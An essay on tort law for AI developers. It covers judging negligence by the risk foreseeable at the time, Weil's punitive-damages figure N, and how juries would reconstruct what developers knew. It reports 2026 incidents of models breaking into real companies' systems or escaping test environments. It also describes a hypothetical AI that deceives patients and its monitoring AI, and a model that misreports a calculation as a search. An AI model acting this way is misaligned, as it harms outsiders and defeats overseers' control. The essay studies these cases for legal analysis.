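# Judging an AI developer's decision by the risk that could be seen at the time

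## What the standard asks of a jury

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever wronged them and recover money. It covers almost every private lawsuit that does not rest on a broken contract, including those over car crashes, botched operations, defective products and assaults. In the United States, each state has its own tort law, which its judges have developed case by case and its legislature can change. AI developers are subject to tort law, so when an AI system hurts someone, a court may have to decide whether the developer did wrong in training, testing, deploying or continuing to run the system. The tortious act is whichever of those decisions the plaintiff sues over.

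The developer makes its decision before anyone knows how it will turn out, and the court judges it afterwards. Lawyers call a judgment from the earlier standpoint *ex ante* and one from the later standpoint *ex post*. The fact-finder in a tort trial (often a jury in the United States, otherwise a judge sitting alone) has to judge the decision ex ante, even though the trial takes place after the outcome is known. If the worry is that an AI system might have caused a catastrophe, the fact-finder has to work out how large a risk a reasonable person would have seen when the decision was made, usually in a case where no catastrophe happened.

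### Negligence

Tort suits usually rest on negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The main alternative is strict liability, under which defendants pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Courts impose it for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and in some product cases. But no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. The first large batch of suits over general-purpose AI models reached the courts only in the last few years, and in several of them the plaintiffs blame chatbots for users' suicides.

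A plaintiff in negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is rarely in doubt for bodily injury, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm, which is why Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would escape liability if its AI sales agent defrauded a customer.

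Causation requires that the breach led to the injury and that the injury was the kind of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, gives the stock example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. The father was negligent, and the injury would not have happened without him. But his conduct was negligent because the gun might go off, and an unloaded gun would have done the same damage to the foot, so he is not liable for it. Negligence also requires actual harm, so nobody has a negligence claim against a developer who takes an outrageous risk that ends up harming no one.

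The remaining issue is breach, which is where the argument about risk takes place. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explained in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that judges resolve questions of law, including what the duty is, and juries resolve questions of fact, including whether the defendant breached it. A judge decides breach instead of the jury only if reasonable people could not disagree about the answer.

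The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), the state's standard instruction, requires jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. It gives them little help, with no numbers and no mention of probability. The word "situation" is the only part of the instruction that covers what the defendant could have known.

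### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave a more explicit version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). He had to decide whether the owner of a barge, the *Anna C*, was partly to blame for its sinking in New York Harbor. Two men from a tug had readjusted the barge's mooring lines. The lines failed, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured its hull. It sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before it broke loose, and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

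Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

The product on the right is the expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If several harms are possible, the expected harm is the sum of their products. Suppose a $500 precaution would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected harm is $1,000, so a reasonable person takes the precaution. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $100, and a reasonable person may skip it.

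Hand put no figure on any of the three variables. He observed that the January days were short, that wartime traffic kept crews constantly moving barges in and out, and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". From this he concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. In its first use, the formula served to organize a yes-or-no judgment.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose Restatements summarize the common law for courts, wrote the same balance into its third Restatement of Torts. Zipursky points out that P and L appear there as the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm. He writes that negligence law is concerned with how much precaution was worth taking from the reasonable person's point of view, though there may also be an answer in hindsight. A risk counts as foreseeable if a reasonable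 person would have foreseen it, even if the defendant did not, and sometimes a reasonable person would have investigated. What defendants did not know but reasonably should have known is called their constructive knowledge.

Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability nebulous and pliable in practice. They note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay for it seems unfair.

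### 1954 spectacles

The best-known statement of the rule about timing is Lord Justice Denning's in the England and Wales Court of Appeal case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954): "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." Two men went into a Chesterfield hospital in October 1947 for minor operations and came out paralyzed from the waist down. To prevent infection, the hospital had been keeping its glass ampoules of spinal anesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anesthetist, Dr. Graham, knew that ampoules could crack and that phenol in the spine was very dangerous, so he inspected each ampoule before using it. The court cleared him because neither he nor competent anesthetists in general knew about invisible cracks in 1947. The book that alerted the British profession came out in 1951.

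In Hand's terms, the burden of taking precautions was very small compared with the possible loss. Graham could have asked a nurse, in one sentence, to have the phenol dyed a deep color, which would probably have exposed the leak. The possible loss was two men's ability to walk. If the court had used the probability of harm as experts understood it in 1954, Graham would surely have lost. He won because a competent anesthetist in 1947 would have put that probability close to zero. If his profession had known better at the time, he would have lost even if he personally hadn't known of the risk.

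American courts have the same rule. They still quote Cardozo's opinion in *Greene v. Sibley* (1931) when they caution against judging a defendant with "the wisdom born of the event".

### Where the question about catastrophe comes from

A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the injury. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. Compensation deters tolerably well as long as the defendant or its insurer can pay, and harm within that limit is called compensable harm. Uninsurable risk is the risk of a catastrophe too large for any award to be collected. A company that might kill a million people faces bankruptcy at worst, and no one could sue after human extinction.

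Weil told Filan that current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, though his own paper sets the threshold at $1 trillion. He would start from a low figure and let developers prove they can insure for more.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors see the same gap and conclude that regulation has to fill it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using tort law instead. If an AI system caused compensable harm that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay compensation for that harm and punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. Courts would award the punitive damages after the near miss because they could not collect them after a catastrophe.

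This would change the law considerably, because punitive damages now require malice or recklessness. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) expects that plaintiffs will seldom be able to prove either against AI developers, and he wants the requirement dropped. He concedes that the scheme deters poorly if near misses are rare. He was due to present the proposal at Harvard College (2026) in February, and a law review is to publish the paper in 2027 under a new title.

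The proposal needs a number, which Weil calls N. In Weil (2024), *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, as of the time of the tortious act. It is the estimate that a reasonable person would have made with the information the developer had, or reasonably should have had, at that time. Written out,

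N = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

where each L is the size of one possible uninsurable catastrophe and each p is the probability that the reasonable person would have given it. This is the right-hand side of Hand's formula, confined to disasters that nobody could pay for. A separate formula of Weil's then shares N out among the injured plaintiffs.

Jurors would hear expert witnesses for both sides, and Weil thinks they should be able to choose a value for N within the range of estimates that a reasonable person should have reached. He does not think N has one correct value. In the interview, he compared this choice to setting damages for pain and suffering, which juries already do without a formula.

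The comparison gives Weil only limited support. Pain and suffering happened, to a person the jurors have usually seen, whereas N puts a dollar value on a harm that did not happen. A range of estimates is also less useful here than in an ordinary negligence trial, where jurors can find a breach by deciding only whether the expected harm was above or below the cost of a precaution. If every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of that cost, it makes no difference which one they pick. Here their choice changes the award, because N is part of it. If reasonable estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the largest defensible N is a hundred times the smallest, and Weil's claim gives jurors no reason to prefer one end to the other.

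### The drug-trial case

Weil illustrates the proposal with an invented case. A company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug, and the system has trouble finding enough participants honestly. Instead of reporting this to the people overseeing it, the system deceives some patients into joining, coerces others, and hides what it is doing. It also deceives a second AI system, less capable but more trusted, that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the patients badly ill, and they sue.

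The system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers and users did not intend. Weil suggests that everyone was lucky, in a sense, because a drug trial exposed the misalignment. The same system might have hidden it until it could do more damage in pursuit of a more ambitious goal. Perhaps it didn't because its goals were narrow, it did not plan far ahead, or it poorly understood its own situation. The people who deployed it could not have relied on any of these limits. They presumably thought it was aligned, or they would not have deployed it.

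Three of the four elements (duty, causation and injury) look straightforward. The injuries are physical, so the duty is clear, and patients who joined because of a lie can say that they would otherwise have stayed away. Breach is the hard part. The patients' lawyers would also have to show that mistreatment of patients was among the risks that made the deployment careless. If it was careless only because of some remote and much larger danger, these injuries fall outside that risk.

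### Three questions and two biases

A jury in the drug-trial case could easily run together three questions:

- Was the decision to deploy reasonable?
- How large was the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it then?
- How large was the risk in fact?

Whether the decision was reasonable depends on both the risk and the burden of precautions. It can be unreasonable to run a small risk that one sentence to a nurse would remove, and reasonable to run a larger one when the burden of every precaution outweighs its benefit. If a legislature made developers strictly liable, as Weil would like, the jury would no longer decide whether the decision was reasonable, but it would still need N to set punitive damages.

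The actual risk can be much higher or lower than the risk that could be seen at the time. In *Roe* the actual danger was serious, but almost none of it was visible. Suppose instead that engineers examine the drug-trial system after the lawsuit begins and establish that it never had any goal beyond finishing the trial, so the actual risk of catastrophe was close to zero. On Weil's definition, this finding does not change N, provided that nobody could reasonably have known it at deployment. A hidden danger that no reasonable test would have revealed does not change N either.

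Two biases make it harder to judge a decision by the risk that could be seen at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more probable or foreseeable once it is known to have happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision worse because it turned out badly, even when the estimated probability of that outcome hasn't changed. Suppose a woman lends her car to her nephew, a careful driver with a clean record, and he crashes it. Her brother, who saw nothing wrong with the loan that morning, shows hindsight bias when he now says that an accident was always likely. Her sister shows outcome bias when she gives the same tiny chance of a crash that she would have given beforehand but still thinks worse of the loan.

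In the drug-trial case, hindsight bias would inflate a juror's estimate of the risk, which would also inflate N. Outcome bias would make the juror judge the decision to deploy more harshly without changing that estimate. An expert who persuaded the whole jury of the right probability would correct for hindsight bias but not for outcome bias.

Weil told Filan that juries need only produce figures that roughly track the risk, because developers respond to the award they expect and errors in both directions average out. He added the condition that juries not be systematically biased. But hindsight bias and outcome bias both work against the defendant, and jurors never hear a negligence case about a deployment that went well.

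## Fixing the decision, its date and what the developer should have known

Under Denning's rule, a court must not judge conduct in 1947 by what was known in 1954. To apply the rule, the court has to know when the decision it is judging was made. The date was clear in *Roe* because the injections and the injuries happened on the same day. A developer makes a series of decisions about an AI system over months or years, and it usually knows more at each one than it did at the one before. The plaintiffs therefore have to name the decision they are suing over, and the jury has to date it.

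### Choosing the act

Suppose the company in the drug-trial case trained the system itself and finished in March 2026. It tested the system in May and put it in charge of the trial on June 1. On September 10 a nurse warned the company that the system had pressured a patient into joining, and the company took until October 20 to switch it off.

The patients' lawyers could sue over the training, the testing, the deployment, or the forty days the company left the system running after the nurse's warning. If they choose the training, jurors have to ask what a reasonable developer would have expected in March of a system that nobody had tested yet. If they choose the forty days, the company's lawyers can hardly argue that nobody could have seen the problem, because the nurse had already warned about it.

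The later act is easier to prove but covers fewer injuries. A patient who joined and took the drug in July cannot blame her injuries on something the company failed to do in September. To recover for everyone, the lawyers need one of the earlier decisions. They will probably sue over both the deployment and the forty days, and the jury could clear the company for the June 1 deployment but still hold it liable for what happened after September 10. For the deployment, N covers the uninsurable risk over the whole period the company could expect the system to run, while for the forty days it covers only the risk of leaving the system on.

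Courts already treat continuing to sell a product as a separate decision. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a drug maker's duty as a continuum that runs from warning patients, through stronger warnings, to taking the drug off the market. A company breaches the duty if it introduces, or continues to sell, a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

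How long a developer keeps making such decisions depends on how it releases the model. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor it, correct it and cut users off, so a jury can ask why it didn't do so on any given day. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and run them. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer then cannot monitor the copies or fix flaws it discovers later. The release is the last decision it controls, though it may still have a duty to warn users. Running a model only inside the company is a separate act. Product liability may not apply to it, because the company sells nothing, but negligence does.

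### The test incidents of 2026

Testing can also hurt outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In such tests, the developer tells a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal for tests meant to measure what a model can do.

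Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests by the same outside firm, Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI's models, by contrast, escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

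The incidents are more useful for showing how to date a decision than as examples of likely lawsuits. Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging anything, so the owner has to pay to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that tort law currently gives the owner no remedy. That conclusion doesn't extend to a break-in that led to physical injury or property damage.

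For a jury, the awkward feature of these incidents is how long they took to come to light.

| Models | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one incident | January 2026 | August | September |
| Claude, three incidents | April or later | July 24 | July 30 |
| Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | September 18 |
| Meta's model | Undisclosed | Late July | August 5 |

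### The same test in June and in October

Suppose a developer that had no part in these incidents ran a similar test in June 2026. Its test environment also had an open internet connection, and its model also broke into a real company. By then Claude and Gemini models had done this several times, but nobody had published anything about it, and apparently nobody had noticed. The two affected organizations that Anthropic first reached in July had not detected the activity either. A jury judging the June test therefore has to leave the earlier incidents out.

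The material the June developer could have read was more general. On May 19, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a risk report in which AI companies described models that got around constraints and took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model's abilities and behavior, had described milder forms of what went wrong in the incidents. One model had searched for users' login credentials during a task, and another, Claude Fable 5, had produced justifications for fixing prices in a simulated business. The exact date matters because Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and a developer that ran its test on June 5 could not have read that card. Gupta and colleagues had also raised doubts in a position paper on May 29, arguing that research on misaligned behavior needed stronger evidence.

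So the June developer can fairly argue that a reasonable person would have thought a break-in unlikely. It may still lose, because the precaution was so easy to take. Anthropic wrote in its July 30 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that neither it nor Irregular had known of the misconfiguration, but that checking every path to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Even a developer that had never heard of an earlier incident could see why a program instructed to attack computers should have no way out. A June developer would resemble Dr. Graham in *Roe*, who inspected every ampoule and still missed the cracks, if it tested the connection and missed some obscure fault, but not if it simply took the testing firm's word that there was no way out.

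By October, the developer could no longer claim ignorance of the risk. OpenAI disclosed its escape on July 21, Anthropic published its report nine days later, and the Meta and Google incidents were public by September 18. A jury judging the October test can therefore treat the May break-ins as notice of the risk, though using them to judge the June test would be hindsight. Denning drew the same distinction in *Roe*, where he said that an anesthetist who overlooked the danger of invisible cracks in 1954 would be negligent.

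A developer deciding in October could also have read how to address the risk. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, sets out the practices Anthropic now asks of outside testers. They should verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, have the model itself probe for ways out under close supervision, state which targets are off limits, and stop any run that breaches those limits. A developer that skipped all this in October would be in something like the position of the defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a case retold in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024). He built a haystack at the edge of his land, and when his neighbor repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, he said he would chance it. He lost the case after the haystack caught fire.

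The disclosures put other developers on notice that a test environment can be open when everyone believes it is closed, and that a model may keep attacking real systems. Notice of these specific dangers was not notice of every danger AI might pose. It is harder to say how far the disclosures should have raised estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

A careful reader's conclusions would also have changed over the summer. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31 it had added two alignment problems to its account. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward treating the real internet as a simulation, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. A developer that tested in mid-August and fixed only its network settings was acting on the best published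 account, but a developer that did the same in October would have been relying on an account Anthropic had withdrawn.

Some developers knew more than the public did. Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July, about seven weeks before Google's incidents became public. A jury judging a decision Google made in August would have to consider what Google had heard privately, but couldn't hold that information against an outsider who had only the published reports.

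Anthropic had evidence of the January break-in in its own files all spring, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of such transcripts. When it started looking on July 23, it found three incidents by the next day, which suggests the search took little effort. But it had just learned from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for, and even so it missed the January incident until August. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have searched those files in the spring without that prompt.

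### Rebuilding the record

Once the plaintiffs have chosen a date, both sides must reconstruct what the developer knew or could have found out by then. Much of the material comes from discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. This works only if someone has kept the documents. After the OpenAI incident, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve everything potentially relevant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026).

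The developer's own evaluations are the most direct evidence. They show what it measured and when, and ignoring a bad result is hard to excuse. A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only what somebody thought to test. For example, Anthropic's audits before release did not detect misalignment this severe, but Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no solution within the permitted bounds.

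Tests that a developer designs after an incident can overstate the risk that could be seen beforehand. Anthropic later built a simulation in which Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried it most, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic designed this test to reproduce a failure it already knew about, so a plaintiff challenging a decision made in June could fairly cite the 80 percent figure to jurors only if a reasonable developer would have built a similar test by then.

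System cards and risk reports are public and dated, so they show what a competitor could have read as well as what the developer knew. But they are selective. METR compared the public version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version understated how fast the company's AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider who relied on the public version would have had a reasonable excuse for underestimating the pace, but Anthropic would not.

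Published research has a similar selection problem. An expert who searches the literature after an accident will use the words that now describe it, and will find the few papers that predicted it sooner than the many that predicted something else. Web pages also change, so a lawyer who wants to prove what a page showed on a given date needs a copy from that date. Anthropic, for example, corrected its July 30 report on August 3, though the correction was trivial.

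Internal messages are the most vivid evidence, and probably the easiest to misuse. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Messages can show that employees had a specific worry and that managers heard it, but they may show only that somebody in a large company worries about almost everything.

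Suppose that in the year before the drug trial, the developer's staff raised 3,000 concerns about the system, and one engineer wrote that it might lie to patients if recruitment went badly. After the injuries, a lawyer quickly finds this message by searching for the word "patients", and it looks like a clear warning. But in May it was one of 3,000 concerns, and most of the others were about things that never happened. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) makes the same point about military intelligence, that anyone can pick out the signals of an attack after it has happened.

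To judge fairly whether a developer should have investigated a warning, we have to consider all the warnings that looked equally serious at the time. If there were 3,000 of them and each cost $2,000 to investigate, checking them all would cost $6 million. If only one turned out to be right, the developer would have spent $6 million to avert one accident. That would be worthwhile if the accident would have done $100 million of damage, but not if it would have done $1 million. So the defense that a warning was one among thousands is reasonable when the possible harm was modest, but weak when the warnings were about catastrophe.

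The real numbers can be far larger. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million. A second review of the flagged transcripts found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Anthropic also says its human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid alarms about flawed training environments as false positives. A jury would want to know how often that happened before deciding whether it was careless.

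State law now requires additional documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there will be no reports under it about a decision made in June or October 2026.

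A developer's framework shows which risks it said it had in mind and what it undertook to do about them. The relevant version is the one in force on the date of the decision. A developer that promised ten precautions and took nine may look worse in court than one that promised three and took all three, even though it took more precautions. Incident reports are useful when they exist, but their absence proves little, because SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in like those of 2026 could fall outside that definition and still be an excellent warning.

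### What the law counts as known

Industry practice is the remaining source for what a developer should have known. A developer deciding in June could say that it did what everyone else did. Several leading developers used Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards.

Hand dealt with this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. The crews would have taken shelter if they had heard the radio forecasts, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply one. Hand still held the owners liable, writing that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court may still find that everyone who followed it was careless.

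The word "available" ties this rule to the date of the decision. Receivers were cheap and reliable in 1928, and checking a network connection was certainly possible in June 2026. Availability is harder to show for the monitor that Anthropic built after the incidents, which can block a model's attempt to escape before it takes effect. The plaintiffs would have to show that a reasonable developer could have had such a monitor by June.

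Courts usually defer more to doctors than to tug owners. The court in *Roe* asked what competent anesthetists knew, and many American states still let medical custom largely determine the standard of care. Ramakrishnan notes that Sharma and Choi have each proposed a professional standard for AI developers, modeled on medicine's. If courts adopted such a standard and deferred to developers as they do to doctors, they could end up judging what each company should have known by the habits of a handful of companies.

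Product liability law has produced a sharper disagreement about whether to judge manufacturers by what could be known at the time, most famously in New Jersey. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. The state's Supreme Court did not allow this defense and treated the manufacturers as if they had known, whether or not anyone could have. The court wanted them to spread the cost of the injuries and to have a reason to invest in safety research. It also doubted that juries could cope with experts speculating about what science might have discovered in a given year if industry had spent more on research.

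Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court largely retreated from *Beshada* and confined it to its own circumstances. The case concerned an antibiotic that discolored a child's teeth. The court held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about, given the information reasonably available or obtainable at the time. It held the manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in the field. Because the manufacturer has the best access to the evidence, the court also required it to prove that the information was not reasonably available.

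Weil's definition of N follows *Feldman* in including constructive knowledge. Under a rule like *Beshada*'s, jurors could skip fixing a date and ask how dangerous the system really was. That would be simpler, but they would no longer be judging the developer's decision. *Feldman* did not resolve the reasonable worry that experts would speculate about what was discoverable.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defects. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is stricter than the one in *Feldman* because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what a reasonable company would have known. In 1997, however, an Advocate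 General at the EU's Court of Justice, discussing the same defense in the older directive, suggested that a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal might not be accessible to a European manufacturer.

Under the new Directive, the relevant time can also include the period after sale in which the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating a model may have to show that the defect stayed undiscoverable throughout. Member states may withdraw the defense for particular kinds of product. The Directive has been in force since December 2024, but countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so as of early December 2026 no court has had a case to apply it to.

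### The incentive not to look

A developer may prefer not to learn about its product's risks if knowing about them makes it liable. Ramakrishnan thinks this is one of the most serious problems with relying on tort law to govern AI. A company that investigates its product can cite its diligence as evidence of reasonable care. But it also creates documents that plaintiffs can use to prove what caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test or report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable requirements for AI, although society depends on developers to find out what their systems might do.

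The events of 2026 fit this account only loosely. Google at first chose not to publicize its incidents, reasoning that they had done no damage, and confirmed them after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It did tell the affected companies and federal authorities. Google may have feared lawsuits, but it may also have been embarrassed. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them and later released details that could help someone suing it.

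The usual reply to Ramakrishnan is that ignorance is no defense. Constructive knowledge includes what a reasonable developer would have learned by testing, so a developer that declines to run an obvious test can still lose in court, and it also gives up its best evidence of care. Ramakrishnan accepts that failing to test can itself be negligent. In the suits over dangerous model behavior that he has looked at, the developers cite their precautions in their defense, and none has argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

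This reply works well for a test as simple as checking an internet connection, but less well when someone has to say what an unrun test would have shown. In the drug-trial case, the patients' expert might claim that a simulated shortage of participants in May would have exposed the system's willingness to lie, but that expert is designing the test already knowing what it needs to find. The company's expert will design one that finds nothing. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax the rules of proof for such plaintiffs, as they have done when a company failed to give a warning and nobody could prove that the victim would have heeded it. That may allow the patients' claim for compensation to succeed, but the jury still would not know how large a risk the missing test would have revealed.

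Ignorance also still saves a developer money under current law, because it usually protects the developer from punitive damages. Weil's proposal would remove much of that advantage by dropping the recklessness requirement, and it could reward testing. Suppose that, without a test, a reasonable person would put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. A test has a one in ten chance of a bad result, which would raise that estimate to one in a hundred. A good result would lower it almost to zero. A developer that deploys without testing has an N based on one in a thousand, while one that tests and deploys only after a good result has an N close to zero.

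The developer gains nothing from the test if it intends to deploy whatever the result. It also gains little if it expects jurors to treat a bad result as damning and a good one as public relations. That expectation has some basis, because juries have punished companies for putting risk calculations in writing. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer that injured someone had failed to investigate the harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, and would prefer a law that requires developers to investigate and lets outsiders check that they are doing it properly before anyone gets hurt.

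## Estimating the chance and size of a catastrophe from the record

Suppose the lawyers in the drug-trial case have collected everything the company knew, or should have known, when it deployed the system on June 1. They have test results, warnings from staff and published research, but no document gives a probability of catastrophe. An expert witness has to estimate N, the expected uninsurable harm, from these documents.

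### The pathway method

Weil outlines a way to do this in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The expert starts by listing pathways, meaning specific ways in which the system could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, such as helping terrorists build a bioweapon. For each pathway, she uses one set of evaluations to estimate the probability that the system is capable of it (c) and another set to estimate the probability that the system would take it if it were capable (a). She multiplies both by the size of the harm (L) and adds up the results:

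c₁a₁L₁ + c₂a₂L₂ + c₃a₃L₃ + …

Engineers have long done similar arithmetic. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which analysts broke a nuclear disaster down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version for AI, in which assessors place each risk in a band instead of giving it a single probability.

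In the drug-trial case, suppose the patients' expert considers one pathway in which the system hides its misalignment, escapes the company's control and does $1 trillion of damage. From the May tests, she estimates a 10 percent chance that the system is capable of this and a 2 percent chance that it would do it if capable.

0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil uses the same 0.2 percent and $1 trillion in his own telling of the case, without explaining how jurors would arrive at them.

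Weil calls the total a lower bound because it leaves out every pathway that nobody listed. If the expert had also listed a pathway with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, N would have been $2.5 billion. But the total may not be a lower bound if the listed estimates are too high or if the list counts the same disaster twice under different descriptions. Weil also suggests looking at broader signs of danger, such as a tendency to seek power, resist being shut down or collude with other AI systems. These could justify an N above the total, but he gives no rule for how far above.

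Other experts could read the same file differently. One might put the chance that the system is capable at 2 percent and the chance that it would act at 1 percent, for a risk of 0.02 percent and an N of $200 million. Another might put them at 40 percent and 5 percent, for a risk of 2 percent and an N of $20 billion. None of these estimates is outlandish on its own, but multiplying them compounds the differences, so the highest N is a hundred times the lowest.

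All three experts also assumed the same $1 trillion of harm, which is just as open to argument. In the interview with Weil, Filan mentioned that US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so $1 trillion equals roughly 100,000 deaths. Weil replied that tort awards are somewhat lower, largely because courts do not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it.

Which catastrophes are included matters even more. Weil gave Filan the example of a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk adds $1 billion to N. The second adds $80 billion, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, so nearly all of N depends on the one-in-a-million estimate.

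### How well evaluations predict behavior

The expert took her 10 percent and 2 percent from tests, so the company's lawyers will ask how well such tests predict what a system does after release. The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real user conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred. They then compared these rates with the newer model's behavior after release.

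Most forecasts came within two to five times the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Their method was much better than OpenAI's older tests at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. For GPT-5.4, though, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

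These failures were fairly common, so researchers could count them. Williams and his co-authors warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10 percent. If a million simulated conversations show no failures, researchers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A system that went on to hold 100 million conversations could still fail about 300 times.

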